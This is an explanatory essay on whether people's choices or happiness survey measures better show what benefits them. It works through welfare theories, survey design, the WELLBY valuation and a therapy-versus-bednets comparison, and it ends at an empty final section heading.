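# Happiness Measures and People's Choices as Evidence of What Benefits Them

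## What counts as a benefit, and how happiness is measured

Researchers have two main kinds of evidence about what is good for people. They can look at what people choose, as economists have mostly done for the past century, or they can ask people how their lives are going and how they feel. The answers to such questions are used to measure subjective well-being. Choices and answers often support the same conclusion, in which case it matters little which one a government relies on, but sometimes they conflict.

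Suppose Ruth leaves a job that pays $60,000 a year for one that pays $85,000 and takes ten more hours a week. A year later, she says she would make the same choice. She rates her satisfaction with life at 7 out of 10, the same as before she changed jobs. But on most days she feels worse than she used to, more tired and more rushed, and she sees less of her friends. Did the new job benefit her?

It benefited Ruth if we judge by her choice, made no difference if we judge by her life satisfaction, and harmed her if we judge by how she felt day to day. She can be honest and right about her choice, her satisfaction and her feelings, and we would still have to decide which of them counts.

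### Welfare and the evidence for it

The puzzle conflates two questions. One is what welfare consists in, where welfare means how well a person's life goes for that person. The other is what an observer can use as evidence of welfare. A survey answer or a choice might be good evidence of welfare without being what welfare is, just as a high temperature is good evidence of an infection without being the infection.

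Philosophers usually distinguish three kinds of theory about what welfare is, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* sets out. Hedonists hold that welfare is the balance of pleasure over pain. If Ruth's worse days outweigh whatever pleasure the money brings, then the job made her life worse, whatever she thinks of it. In the best-known objection, Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experience they liked, such as that of writing a great novel, while they floated in a tank. Many people say they would not plug in, which suggests that they want to write the novel and not merely to feel as if they had. Hedonists can answer that people get more pleasure from activities they value for their own sake, so hedonism itself explains why the machine repels them. That reply does not settle the argument, but it does make the machine alone a poor reason to dismiss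 hedonism.

Desire theorists hold that welfare is preference satisfaction, which means getting what one prefers, not feeling satisfied. The legal scholar Matthew Adler (2013), in *Happiness Surveys and Public Policy*, gives the example of someone who wants her peers to like her. If they laugh at her behind her back, her preference is unsatisfied even if she never finds out. He also offers a test for telling theories apart, which is whether two lives with exactly the same mental states could differ in how good they are for the person living them. A hedonist must say they could not, but a desire theorist can say they could. A weakness of desire theories is that satisfying some desires seems to do a person no good. Derek Parfit imagined a free and plentiful drug that gives no pleasure but creates a strong craving every morning. Someone who takes it satisfies one more desire each day, yet had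 no reason to start. Many desire theorists therefore count only a person's preferences about her life as a whole, or those she would have if she knew all the relevant facts.

The remaining theories list goods, such as knowledge and friendship, that make a life better for reasons other than the pleasure they bring or the desires they satisfy. On this view, whether the job benefits Ruth depends on how it affects her friendships and what she achieves in it. Critics find this élitist, since the list may include things a person neither wants nor enjoys. Some defenders respond that a good counts only if the person also enjoys or wants it.

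None of these theories settles which data to collect. Someone who thinks that welfare is happiness may still trust choices, believing that people know what they enjoy better than any official does and choose accordingly. The philosopher Daniel Hausman has defended a general version of this idea, which Gil Hersch, in *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?*, lays out as three conditions. Whatever welfare turns out to be, a choice is evidence of what is good for the chooser if she has true beliefs about her options, is a competent judge of what is good for her, and is aiming at her own good. In *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics* (2009), Hausman and Michael McPherson argue that welfare is not the satisfaction of preferences, because people often want things for reasons other than their own interest and false beliefs can lead them to prefer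 what is worse for them. If Ruth took the job to pay for her mother's care, for example, her choice is weak evidence that the job was good for Ruth.

The opposite pairing is just as coherent. *What good is happiness?* (Fleurbaey, Schokkaert and Decancq, 2008) holds that policy should respect people's own judgements about what makes a life good. It uses satisfaction surveys to work out how much respondents care about health, income and other parts of life, but does not treat the satisfaction score as the measure of welfare. Adler accepts that surveys could in principle provide this information but thinks they do so badly, partly because people may use the scale differently. This dispute is about evidence, so two people who agree entirely about what welfare is could still have it.

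Hersch objects that if common sense gives us reason to think people are decent judges of their own good when they choose, it gives us the same reason when they fill in a survey. Hausman's argument then gives no reason to prefer choices to surveys when the two disagree. This seems right, and it means that we can stay neutral about what welfare is only while the measures agree. In a case like Ruth's, we have to say either that one measure is mistaken or that it measures the wrong thing. When Dolan and Peasgood (2008) compare measures in *Measuring well-being for public policy*, they consider separately whether a measure is about the right concept for policy and whether it captures that concept well.

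### How the measurements are taken

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, publishes guidelines for national statistical offices. Its *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025) divides the subject into life evaluation, affect and eudaimonia. Life evaluation is a considered judgement of one's life, affect is how good or bad a person feels at a particular time, and eudaimonia is a sense that one's life has meaning and that one is living it well.

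The OECD's *Core and extended survey modules* (2025) words the standard life evaluation question as "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?" Respondents answer from 0, "not at all satisfied", to 10, "completely satisfied". The question is meant to elicit a judgement, not a report of mood. The OECD advises any statistical office with room for only one question to use this one. Older surveys, including the World Values Survey (1 to 10) and the British Household Panel Survey (1 to 7), use close variants with different scales.

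The Cantril ladder, named after the psychologist Hadley Cantril, measures a similar judgement without using the word "satisfied". Respondents picture a ladder with steps numbered from 0 to 10, where the top is the best possible life for them and the bottom is the worst. They then say which step they are on now. The polling company Gallup uses the ladder in its World Poll, and the country rankings in the *World Happiness Report* are based on the answers.

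General happiness questions leave open whether people should judge their lives or recall their moods. Fleurbaey and colleagues suspect that most people do some of each, in proportions that vary from person to person. Interviewers for the US General Social Survey, for example, ask people how things are these days, taken all together, and offer the answers "very happy", "pretty happy" and "not too happy". Respondents to the University of Michigan's Surveys of Consumers answer yes or no to the statement "Much of the time during the past week, you felt you were happy".

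Measures of affect are meant to record feelings themselves. In the simplest, respondents answer questions about how much of the previous day they felt happy, worried, calm or sad, from 0 ("not at all") to 10 ("all of the time"). Yesterday may have been unusual for any one person, so the OECD considers these questions unsuitable for surveys of fewer than 2,000 people. The answers could show how a large group of people with jobs like Ruth's tend to feel, but they would be weak evidence of how Ruth herself tends to feel.

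Experience sampling is better suited to measuring one person's happiness. Ruth would carry a device, usually her phone, that prompted her at random moments to record what she was doing and how she felt. This is intrusive, and researchers often use the day reconstruction method as a cheaper substitute. Respondents divide the previous day into episodes and rate each one from memory. In a study that Adler describes, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his collaborators tried the method on working women in Texas. The women scored each episode from 0 ("not at all") to 6 ("very much") for several feelings. The researchers averaged three of the scores (happy, warm or friendly, enjoyment) into a figure for positive affect, and six others, such as frustrated and worried, into one for negative affect. If Ruth gave a late meeting 2 for happy, 1 for warm and 3 for enjoyment, her positive affect for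 the meeting would be 2. Some statistical offices do something similar with time-use diaries, in which people log their activities through the day and answer the question "Was this moment pleasant or unpleasant?" for each one, on a scale from −3 to +3.

The OECD's main question about eudaimonia is how far people feel that "the things you do in your life are worthwhile", again from 0 to 10. The OECD warns translators not to turn this into a question about whether life is worth living. Respondents decide for themselves what is worthwhile. If Ruth's new work matters more to her, she might well give a higher answer than she did a year ago, even as her evenings get worse.

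Economists who work from choices also have more than one method. A revealed preference is a ranking of options inferred from what a person actually chooses. Ruth took the new job when she could have kept the old one, so economists infer that she ranks it higher. A stated preference is a ranking given in answer to a hypothetical choice. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) used a scenario close to Ruth's. They asked people whether they would choose a job paying $80,000 that allows about 7.5 hours of sleep on work nights or one paying $140,000 that allows about six. They separately asked which job would give a happier life as a whole. Hypothetical questions can cover options that no market offers, but people may not do what they say they would, so economists generally prefer evidence from real choices. However, Benjamin and colleagues note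 that temptation, social pressure and bargaining within a family can lead people to choose something other than what they prefer.

### What economists have meant by "utility"

Much of the history of this disagreement concerns the word "utility". Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher who founded modern utilitarianism, opened his main work of 1789 with the claim that pain and pleasure are humanity's "two sovereign masters". He understood utility in terms of pleasure and pain, which he thought of as quantities that grew with the length and intensity of an experience and could in principle be added up. Economists kept roughly this meaning through the nineteenth century.

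Economists stopped treating utility as an amount of pleasure in the early twentieth century. Pleasure is inside people's heads, and no one had a convincing way to compare one person's with another's. The British economist Lionel Robbins argued that economics could not measure feelings in this way and did not need to. He argued that it could explain how people act when resources are scarce by assuming only that each person has a stable ranking of the options. Utility then became a label for the ranking. A utility function u assigns a number to every option so that u(x) is greater than u(y) whenever the person ranks x above y, and the numbers carry no other information. Scoring Ruth's old job 1 and her new job 2 represents her ranking, and so does scoring them 1 and 1,000. Neither pair of numbers shows how much better the new job is for her, or whether she gained more from it than a colleague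 would have.

Survey measures began returning to economics in the 1970s with Richard Easterlin's work on income and happiness. The old meaning of utility came back with them, often without anyone noting the change. Easterlin wrote in one article that he would use happiness, satisfaction, utility, well-being and welfare interchangeably. Adler asks readers to imagine a financial economist's reaction to someone who did the same with income, consumption and wealth. *Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) gave the two meanings separate names. "Decision utility" is the weight an outcome has in a person's choice, and "experienced utility" is how good or bad the outcome feels. In 2009 a commission set up by the French president and led by the economists Joseph Stiglitz, Amartya Sen and Jean-Paul Fitoussi recommended that statistical offices collect subjective well-being data. By 2023,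 according to the OECD, close to 90% of its member countries were asking about life satisfaction in nationally representative surveys.

Data on choices and on happiness are now plentiful, and there are four main positions on which should count when they conflict. Some economists and philosophers trust choices, at least those of informed adults, and would conclude that Ruth gained from her new job. Others trust life satisfaction, which lets them count benefits in a common unit, the WELLBY (one point on the 0-to-10 scale for one person for one year). They would conclude that the job left her no better or worse off. Those who trust moment-to-moment feelings, added up over time, would say that it harmed her. A fourth group, including Fleurbaey and colleagues, would look at many aspects of Ruth's life and weight them by her own preferences, so their verdict would depend on whether she thinks the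 extra pay is worth the tiredness and lost company, once she has considered everything.

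## The case for trusting people's choices

Economists who would judge Ruth's new job by the fact that she chose it usually start with how much she knew at the time. She knew what she wanted the extra $25,000 for, how well she copes with long days and how much she would miss her friends. No official knows these things about her, and no one could learn them from a satisfaction score of 7. She could also consider goals that may never affect her mood. If she wants to leave money to her nieces when she dies, that can influence her choice of job, but it probably would not show up in a record of her feelings.

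Ruth also had a reason to choose carefully, because she would have to live with the lost evenings if she misjudged the job. A survey respondent who answers 7 when 6 would be more accurate loses nothing, and so has little reason to think hard. Hersch cites a 1983 experiment in which finding a dime on a copying machine raised people's reported happiness with their lives as a whole. It is hard to believe that a dime would have changed which job Ruth took. Only revealed preferences have this advantage, because people who answer hypothetical questions about jobs don't have to live with their answers either.

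### Willingness to pay

Choices can also put very different goods on one scale. A person's willingness to pay for something is the most money she would give up to get it. For a burden, the measure is the least money she would accept to take it on. Suppose Ruth would have worked the ten extra hours a week for another $15,000 a year, but not for less. She gets $25,000, so by this measure she gains $10,000 a year. A city council deciding between a park and a faster bus route could estimate the park's value to residents from how much more people pay for homes near parks, and the bus route's value from what commuters pay to save time. Cost-benefit analysis, which many governments use to compare policies, adds up amounts like these.

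Such figures are much better at ranking one person's options than at comparing people. A wealthy resident might pay $500 a year for the park and a poor one only $50, even if the poor resident has no garden and would benefit more. An analyst can give extra weight to poorer people's dollars, but people's choices do not show how much.

### Preferences as evidence of welfare

The simplest justification for relying on choices is that welfare just is preference satisfaction. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* supports a version of this view that counts only informed preferences. Hausman (2022) explains in *Enhancing welfare without a theory of welfare* that equating the two allowed economists to let individuals determine what makes their own lives better or worse. He thinks the findings of behavioural economics, which studies how people's decisions depart from the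 textbook model of rational choice, have undermined this deference.

Hausman and McPherson rest the case for trusting people's choices on the weaker claim that preferences are evidence of welfare. People who are looking after their own interests try to choose what will benefit them, and they tend to succeed if they have the facts right and judge their interests reasonably well. The inference from what people prefer to what is good for them depends on these three conditions, and each can fail.

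The chooser may have false beliefs. In one of Hersch's examples, someone drinks a beverage without knowing that it contains arsenic. Her choice shows that she wanted a drink, not that arsenic is good for her. The obvious remedy is to work out what she would have chosen if she had known. That is easy with arsenic, but some choices vary for reasons other than missing facts. A diner who knows all about both fruit and cake might take whichever is at the front of the counter, and may have no settled preference between them. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* criticises economists who try to recover people's true preferences by correcting their choices for error, on the grounds that they are imagining a rational agent inside each person.

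She may instead be a poor judge of her own good, in which case more information will not help. Someone with severe depression might fully understand a treatment and still refuse it because she thinks nothing could make her life better. To learn what would benefit her, an observer needs evidence other than her choice, such as how people in her position fared after treatment.

People may also choose something without aiming at their own good. Hersch describes a mildly hungry person who gives her sandwich to a famished stranger, knowing that she will be worse off. Thousands of people might each pay $20 to protect a forest they will never visit. The total may be an excellent reason to protect the forest, but it would be a mistake to count it as a gain in their welfare in a cost-benefit analysis. Hersch puts weak-willed smokers in the same category, since they know they would be better off quitting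 but smoke anyway. In all these cases, the evidential argument gives a government little reason to satisfy the preference for the chooser's own sake.

Hausman proposes that governments judge whether the conditions hold by using platitudes, such as that enjoyment makes a life better and illness makes it worse. One objection is that officials who know that much about welfare could act on the platitudes directly, without looking at people's choices. Hersch suggests a more charitable reading, in which officials use the obvious cases to learn in what kinds of situation people choose well. They then trust choices in similar situations where the better option isn't obvious, such as whether school uniforms should be cotton or polyester.

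That still requires some confidence that people choose well in the new situation. Sarch (2015), in *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, argues that Hausman and McPherson have yet to show that self-interested preferences are reliable enough, or that they are the best evidence available. How reliable they are probably depends on the choice. People buy groceries every week and soon find out whether they like them, but they change careers only a few times, and it can take months to discover what a new one is like. Ruth's statement a year later that she would make the same choice is better evidence than the choice itself because by then she knew the job, though she may have been reluctant to admit a mistake. Researchers have tested a related question, whether people choose the option they expect to make them happiest, by asking for both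 a choice and a prediction.

Despite these difficulties, Hausman (2010) argues in *Hedonism and Welfare Economics* that economists should not switch to happiness as the better measure of welfare, because "happiness" is too ambiguous and the objections to equating it with welfare are too serious. Others rely on choices out of respect for people's autonomy, or because preferences are easier to handle mathematically. Hersch points out that neither is a reason to think that choices measure well-being more accurately. The economist Robert Sugden, for example, defends people's opportunity to choose without claiming that they choose what is good for them.

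### What the experience machine adds

If many people would refuse to plug in to Nozick's experience machine, which simulates any experience they like, they seem to want more than good feelings. Their choices could reflect this, but measures of affect could not, because a person in the machine would feel wonderful. She would probably also report high life satisfaction, since she would believe that her simulated achievements were real.

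The main reply is that people are biased towards the status quo. Plugging in means giving up the life they already have, and people tend to resist large changes, whatever they are. In 2010, the philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested this by asking students to imagine learning that they had spent their whole life in a machine and could now disconnect. Only about half wanted to leave. Nearly all wanted to stay if they would wake up as a prisoner, but about half still wanted to stay if they would wake up as a rich artist in Monaco. In a 2014 paper, Dan Weijers asked what would be best for a stranger who had already spent half his life in a machine without knowing it. A large majority of his participants had rejected the machine in Nozick's version, but they split almost evenly over the stranger.

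These results suggest that attachment to one's present life explains much of the reluctance to plug in. It cannot explain why about half of De Brigard's students wanted to leave the machine, because in the reversed scenario their present life was inside it. Some may have been curious or hoped that real life would be more pleasant, but others probably cared about living in the real world. The argument therefore supports a weaker claim, that many people, though perhaps not most, care about more than their mental states. This is a reason to trust people's choices only if getting the other things they care about is good for them. A hedonist can reply that wanting to live in the real world is like wanting to give someone a sandwich in Hausman and McPherson's example, because in both cases people sincerely prefer something that does not benefit them.

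### When choosing affects the chooser

If the act of choosing affects a person, her choices can mislead an observer even when she is well informed and competent. *Welfare and the Act of Choosing* (Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky, 2024) illustrates this with Norma, a character taken from the economists Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin. Norma has to divide some money between herself and a friend. She would love to have all of it, but she cannot bear to be responsible for leaving her friend with nothing, so she splits it equally. She really wants someone else to make the decision and give her everything.

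A made-up example shows why none of Norma's choices could reveal this. Suppose the whole sum is worth 10 to her and half of it is worth 6. If she takes everything when she could have shared, guilt reduces its value to her from 10 to 3, so she shares and gets 6. If a third party handed her the whole sum and she had no say, she would get 10. Now suppose she can delegate the decision to someone who will give her everything. If she delegates, she will feel just as guilty, because she could have shared, and will again end up with 3. She therefore refuses to delegate and splits the money. An observer would conclude that an equal split is best for her, although she wants to be handed the whole sum, which would be worth 4 more to her.

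Bernheim and colleagues express preferences like Norma's in a formula:

U(X, x) = u(x) − [v* − v(x)]

Here X is the set of available options and x is the one she ends up with. The term u(x) is what x is worth to her apart from guilt, v(x) is how virtuous it is, and v* is the virtue of the most virtuous option in X. The penalty in brackets is zero if x is the only option, as when someone else imposes it.

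The same difficulty arises without guilt. If we add to any person's utility an amount W(X) that depends only on her set of options X, the utility of every option in that set changes equally, so she makes the same choices as before. But the addition can completely change which set of options she is better off having. Ruth's choice, for instance, is evidence that she preferred the new job once she had the offer, but not that receiving the offer made her better off. Perhaps turning it down would have felt like cowardice, and she would have been happier if she had never received it.

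Economists have tried to solve this problem by letting people choose whether to face a choice, for example by paying to avoid a request for a donation. But people may well feel guilty about avoiding the request. Bernheim and colleagues prove that this method works only if one assumes that the earlier choice has no emotional effects of its own, and that data on such choices cannot test the assumption.

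### Combining choices with reports of feelings

Asking Norma how satisfied she is would take her guilt into account, but Bernheim and colleagues think her answer would give arbitrary weights to the different parts of her well-being. Suppose Norman's well-being depends only on hunger and fatigue, which he would score at 3 and 6, where higher is better. If he rates his happiness at 4, he has given hunger twice the weight of fatigue. If he rates his satisfaction at 5, he has given fatigue twice the weight of hunger. The weights depend on what he takes the two words to mean, and there is no reason to think that either set is the right one.

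They propose using reports to describe feelings and choices to decide how much each feeling matters. Participants first rate how each option makes them feel, or would make them feel, on several scales. The researchers then estimate how much weight participants give each feeling, based on the options they choose. Finally, the researchers collect the same ratings when someone else makes the decision and apply the weights to these new ratings. If Norma's choices show that she strongly dislikes guilt, and she reports no guilt when a third party gives her the money, the method can detect that she is better off that way.

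They tried this with 2,740 people recruited online in 2021, and based their main estimates on 2,365 of them. Participants divided small sums with a stranger. In one game, they could take $2 and give the stranger $2, or take $4 and give nothing. In other rounds a computer imposed the split, and the stranger would learn that the participant was not responsible. Participants rated their guilt, pride, financial satisfaction, sense of fairness, sense of unfairness, happiness and overall satisfaction from 1 to 5.

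Depending on the amounts, between 32% and 83% chose the more equal split. Happiness and satisfaction strongly predicted what people chose, but other feelings mattered too. With all other ratings held constant, raising an option's guilt rating from lowest to highest made people 13 percentage points less likely to choose it, while the same change in its financial satisfaction rating made them 28 points more likely. The estimates barely changed when the researchers corrected for random error in the happiness ratings, which could in principle produce this pattern.

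The researchers then converted welfare into dollars, based on how much participants benefited when the computer gave them money and the stranger got nothing. For the same split, participants were better off on average when the computer decided, by $1.03 for the less equal splits and $0.37 for the more equal ones. Guilt could explain the first difference, but the second is surprising, because people took more pride in an equal split they had chosen themselves. The second difference seems to arise partly because choosing made them aware of the money they were passing up. When participants also saw the alternative the computer had rejected, the difference for the more equal splits fell to $0.17, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, but it was still $0.76 for the less equal ones.

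A government that copied participants' own choices would therefore overestimate how much they gain from more equal splits. Across all participants and both options, the advantage of the more equal split was $0.80 greater when people chose for themselves than when the computer chose for them. An observer who ignored this difference would overstate the share of participants better off with the more equal split by 7% to just over 15%, depending on the game. These figures leave out the stranger's welfare, which might well justify the more equal split anyway. They also come from decisions over a few dollars, so they do not show how large the error would be for a choice like Ruth's.

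The researchers' March 2025 surveys suggest that the act of choosing matters for larger decisions too, though not always in the same direction. In one, they described raising the penalty for withdrawing retirement savings early from 10% to 30%, as a way to help people control their spending. While 44.0% of respondents thought the higher penalty would make them better off if they chose it themselves, only 19.3% thought so if the government imposed it. Unlike Norma, who would rather someone else decided, these respondents seem to resent having the decision made for them. An official who saw many savers volunteer for the penalty would therefore overestimate the benefit of making it compulsory. However, the way the question was asked may explain part of the gap, since people asked to imagine choosing a penalty may also imagine having a good reason to want it.

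The method also assumes that people's basic desires are about their own mental states. The experience machine puts this in doubt, and Bernheim and colleagues acknowledge that it is contentious. The assumption seems to have done little harm in their experiment, since participants showed almost no tendency to favour the more equal split beyond what their ratings predicted. But participants who rated a split as very unfair may have been reporting a belief about it as well as a feeling, and they might have acted on that belief because they cared what happened to the stranger. The assumption is harder to accept for a decision like Ruth's, because she presumably wants to be good at her new job as well as to feel that she is. If she felt she was good at it, ratings of her feelings would be the same whether or not she was right.

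## The case for life satisfaction as the measure of benefit

Bernheim and colleagues distrusted satisfaction scores because each one depends on how the respondent weights the different parts of life. Economists who favour life satisfaction think this weighting is the best thing about the measure. To answer the question, Ruth has to set her pay against her tiredness and her friends, and she, rather than an official, decides how much each one counts. *A Happy Choice* (Frijters, Clark and colleagues, 2019) argues on these grounds that the UK government should adopt well-being as its goal and life satisfaction as its working measure. Richard Layard, a co-author, has made the case for decades. The Happier Lives Institute, a research organisation, uses much the same measure to compare charities.

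The question is also easy to ask. Only about 1% of respondents in the large British and German household surveys leave it blank, fewer than for questions about income. Because surveys have included it for so long, researchers can often use existing data to find out how satisfaction changes when people lose a job or fall ill. It also covers things that nobody buys or sells, such as relief from loneliness, because lonely people can report their satisfaction in surveys.

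The case for life satisfaction depends on people's answers carrying information about their lives, and they do. Frijters and colleagues point out that friends and relatives can guess fairly well how happy someone will say they are, that workers with low job satisfaction are more likely to quit, and that unhappy married people are more likely to separate. It is harder to show that people give each part of their lives the right weight when they answer.

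### What a condition is worth in income

Researchers who want to know how much a condition matters compare large numbers of people who have it with people who don't. In the simplest version they fit this equation:

life satisfaction = a + b × ln(income) + c × X + other characteristics + error

X is 1 for people with the condition, such as chronic pain, and 0 for everyone else. The coefficient c is the difference in satisfaction between people with and without the condition who are otherwise alike, and b measures how much satisfaction rises with income. Because the equation uses the logarithm of income, ln(income), doubling a low income adds as much satisfaction as doubling a high one.

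The equation implies an income that would make up for the condition. Multiplying someone's income by m adds b × ln(m) to her satisfaction, while the condition changes it by c, which is negative. The two effects cancel when b × ln(m) = −c, so m = exp(−c/b).

Suppose c is −0.5 and b is 0.5. The multiple is then exp(1), or about 2.7, so someone with chronic pain would need an income of about $109,000 to be as satisfied as a similar person without pain who has an income of $40,000. If b were only 0.25, the multiple would be exp(2), or about 7.4, and the person with pain would need nearly $300,000.

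Published estimates of b are often even smaller. Frijters and colleagues list a fall of 0.46 points for a British worker who becomes unemployed and a rise of only 0.14 for one whose household income doubles, which implies that b is about 0.2. Putting this b and the 0.46-point fall into the formula gives a multiple of nearly ten. Few people would believe that someone with a household income of £30,000 would need almost £300,000 to be as satisfied out of work.

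One explanation is that b is too low because surveys measure income badly. A study of 3,362 Swedish lottery winners supports this. Their prizes averaged close to $100,000, and the lottery was for members of the country's Labour Party, so most were not keen gamblers. At least four years after winning, a 10% increase in lifetime income still raised their satisfaction by about 0.04 points, which Frijters and colleagues describe as easily twice the usual estimate. This implies that b is about 0.42, which would cut the multiple for unemployment from ten to three.

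The estimate of c can also be wrong, since people who are dissatisfied for other reasons may be more likely to lose their jobs. Even with perfect data, the ratio of c to b could depend on whether each step on the satisfaction scale represents the same change in satisfaction. Or the estimates may be right, and money may do less for satisfaction than people expect.

The same equation shows how little can be learned from Ruth's own answers. If b is 0.5, raising her pay from $60,000 to $85,000 should add about 0.17 points, before subtracting anything for the longer hours. She can only answer in whole numbers, so she could easily have gained or lost that much and still said 7 both times. Someone who trusts life satisfaction would learn more from the answers of thousands of people who made similar moves.

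### The WELLBY and its price

One WELLBY is a one-point increase in one person's life satisfaction for one year. Raising one person's life satisfaction by a quarter of a point for four years produces one WELLBY, and so does raising two people's by half a point for one year. Adding up changes in this way assumes that a point is worth the same to everyone and at every level of the scale. The WELLBY extends the idea of the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), a year of life in full health, which health services use to compare treatments.

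Suppose a trial finds that a programme raises participants' satisfaction by 0.2 points for two years. Each participant gains 0.4 WELLBYs, so if the programme costs £1,000 per participant, it costs £2,500 per WELLBY. Frijters and colleagues propose that a government with a fixed budget should fund programmes in order of cost per WELLBY, starting with the lowest, until the money runs out. If the last programme it can afford costs £4,000 per WELLBY, any new proposal has to cost less than that. *Wellbeing as the Goal of Policy* (2021) recommends the same rule, and adds that well-being is the outcome that most determines whether governments are re-elected.

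This rule doesn't require a price for a WELLBY, but cost-benefit analysis does. The UK Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021) sets it at £13,000 in 2019 prices, with a range from £10,000 to £16,000. At £13,000, the programme above would produce benefits worth £5,200 per participant.

The £13,000 is the midpoint of two estimates. For the lower one, officials started from the government's existing value for a QALY, about £70,000 in 2019 prices. People with no health problems rate their satisfaction at about 8 on average, and officials assumed that a life no better than death would rate 1. A QALY is then worth seven points of satisfaction for a year, which makes each point worth about £10,000. The choice of 1 was a judgement call. A small British study had put that level at around 2, which would make each point worth about £11,700.

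For the higher estimate, officials divided average earnings by the coefficient on log income:

£30,673 ÷ 1.96 ≈ £15,600

This is what one more point would cost if people could buy satisfaction in very small amounts at the going rate. But the coefficient of 1.96 is nearly ten times the 0.2 implied by the British figure that Frijters and colleagues list. A coefficient of 0.2 would make a WELLBY worth roughly £150,000, and the Swedish lottery result would make it worth about £73,000. HM Treasury warns that these values are very sensitive to the estimated effect of income, and it chose its method largely for consistency with the values the government already used for health. Those health values came from surveys of what people would pay, so the lower estimate of a WELLBY's value depends on stated preferences.

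The Treasury applies the same price to everyone, whatever their income. This avoids the bias towards richer people that comes with adding up what each person would pay.

The guidance compares life-satisfaction estimates of the harm flooding does to households with estimates based on stated preferences. The water company Anglian Water commissioned a study that matched its flood records to official survey data on well-being. At £13,000 per WELLBY, sewage flooding inside a home does about £145,000 of harm per property, compared with £101,500 when researchers asked customers what they would pay. For sewage flooding outside the home, the figures are about £16,400 and £7,200. The two methods rank the types of flood in the same order, but the satisfaction figures are consistently higher. The Treasury suggests that this is partly because they come from people who had been flooded, while the customers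 who were asked what they would pay were thinking about reducing a hypothetical risk.

Some benefits are too small or brief for life satisfaction measures to detect. The Treasury advises against using them to value a single trip to the cinema or a slight improvement in road safety. It also warns that satisfaction data rarely reflect the value people place on knowing something exists, such as a forest they will never visit.

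The price has not changed since 2021, except that analysts adjust it for inflation and income growth. The UK government's *Green Book* (2026), the manual departments follow when they appraise spending, was revised in February. It defines the WELLBY and refers readers to the supplementary guidance for its value. Under its guidance, officials should rank valuation methods by reliability, and it describes well-being valuation last, after market prices and revealed and stated preferences. In June, according to Hansard's *Parliamentary Debates* (2026), the official record of Parliament, the MP Peter Lamb asked the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, whether she planned to update the well-being guidance. She cited the 2021 document and the February revision and promised him a meeting with a minister, but announced no update.

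### Comparing therapy with bednets

Counting in WELLBYs can change which charity looks best. The Against Malaria Foundation distributes insecticide-treated bednets, which prevent children from dying of malaria, and GiveWell, an American charity evaluator, has ranked it among the best charities for more than a decade. StrongMinds offers group therapy to women with depression, mainly in Uganda and Zambia. According to The Unjournal's *Linear WELLBYs for Comparing Interventions* (2026), a briefing for a research workshop, the Happier Lives Institute estimated in November 2024 that StrongMinds produces about 40 WELLBYs per $1,000. At that rate, StrongMinds could be more cost-effective than bednets.

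Whether StrongMinds produces more WELLBYs per dollar than bednets depends on how many WELLBYs there are in a saved life. Suppose, for illustration, that bednets save one child for every $5,000, and that the child lives another 60 years with a satisfaction of 5. If any score above 0 is better than not being alive, the bednets produce 60 × 5 = 300 WELLBYs, while $5,000 spent on StrongMinds produces 200. If life is only worth living above a score of 2, the bednets produce 60 × (5 − 2) = 180, fewer than StrongMinds. The therapy estimate is the same in both cases because it counts only changes in the satisfaction of people who would be alive anyway.

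GiveWell's objections concern the therapy estimate. Trials of StrongMinds have mostly measured symptoms of depression, which evaluators must convert into points of life satisfaction. The trials also typically follow participants for only three to six months, so evaluators have to guess how long the benefits last. GiveWell also worries that participants may say what they think the researchers hope to hear, and that studies with disappointing results go unpublished. These are good reasons to doubt the figure of 40, but most of them would apply to any comparison of treating depression with preventing deaths.

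### Complement or replacement?

Frijters and colleagues accept that life satisfaction is an imperfect measure. People can lie about it, survey design can influence their answers, and estimates are imprecise without large samples. But early versions of the QALY were crude too, and health services improved them by using them. Frijters and colleagues want governments to adopt life satisfaction until there is a better measure, and to publish a list of the best current estimates of what affects it. Critics would then have to offer better estimates instead of only finding fault.

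They expect this to shift spending towards mental health. In British data, a diagnosis of depression or anxiety accounts for 46% of the explained variation in adult life satisfaction, compared with 10% for income. However, the researchers could explain only 19% of the variation, so the diagnosis accounts for roughly 9% of the total. Depression also consists partly of feeling bad about one's life, so some of the connection is there by definition.

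Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2019), in *Self-reported wellbeing indicators are a valuable complement to traditional economic indicators*, agree that governments should collect these data, but think the measures are not ready to compete with economic ones. Their main objection is that a single question leaves out some of what people care about. Their standard is what people would choose for themselves if fully informed and unbiased. Someone who thinks that welfare is the same as being satisfied with one's life could reject this standard. Frijters and colleagues cannot easily do so, because they defend the measure partly by saying that it respects people's own judgement.

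Nobody can observe ideal choices, so Benjamin and colleagues studied real choices that people had considered carefully. They surveyed 561 American medical students who had just ranked the hospital training programmes they wanted to join. They estimated from the rankings how much of one feature, such as prestige, students would give up for more of another. They then did the same with how happy or satisfied the students expected to be in each programme. The two estimates typically differed by 60% or more. For example, if the rankings implied that one feature mattered twice as much as another, a 60% difference would make the second estimate either 3.2 times as much or 0.8 times as much.

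The two groups also draw different lessons from the earlier study in which people chose between higher pay and more sleep. Expected happiness alone explained 38% of the variation in choices, and adding eleven other aspects of life raised this to 41%, which Frijters and colleagues consider a small gain. Benjamin and colleagues emphasise that people were more likely to choose the option with the higher income than to expect it to make them happier or more satisfied. Both groups can be right, because a measure can predict most choices well and still consistently undervalue money. An error in the value of money affects every figure that analysts convert into pounds. Benjamin and colleagues note that Frijters and colleagues concede that the large sums implied by small income coefficients fail "the smell test".

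Benjamin and colleagues are also troubled by the finding that American women's reported happiness fell between 1972 and 2006, although their lives improved on many objective measures. They are confident that women became better off, so they doubt that the reports capture everything that matters. This is weaker evidence than the students' choices, because it depends on assuming that the objective measures are the better guide.

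They would rather ask about many aspects of well-being and weight the answers by people's own preferences, although they admit that this would cost more and be harder to explain to the public. They warn that governments replacing economic indicators with life satisfaction may only be exchanging one incomplete measure for another. The risk is greatest where good evidence from choices already exists, as with a commuter railway whose passengers pay to save time. For a programme that treats depression or loneliness, there may be no such evidence, and a rough estimate of its effect on life satisfaction is more useful than leaving the benefit out.

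## The case for moment-to-moment feelings

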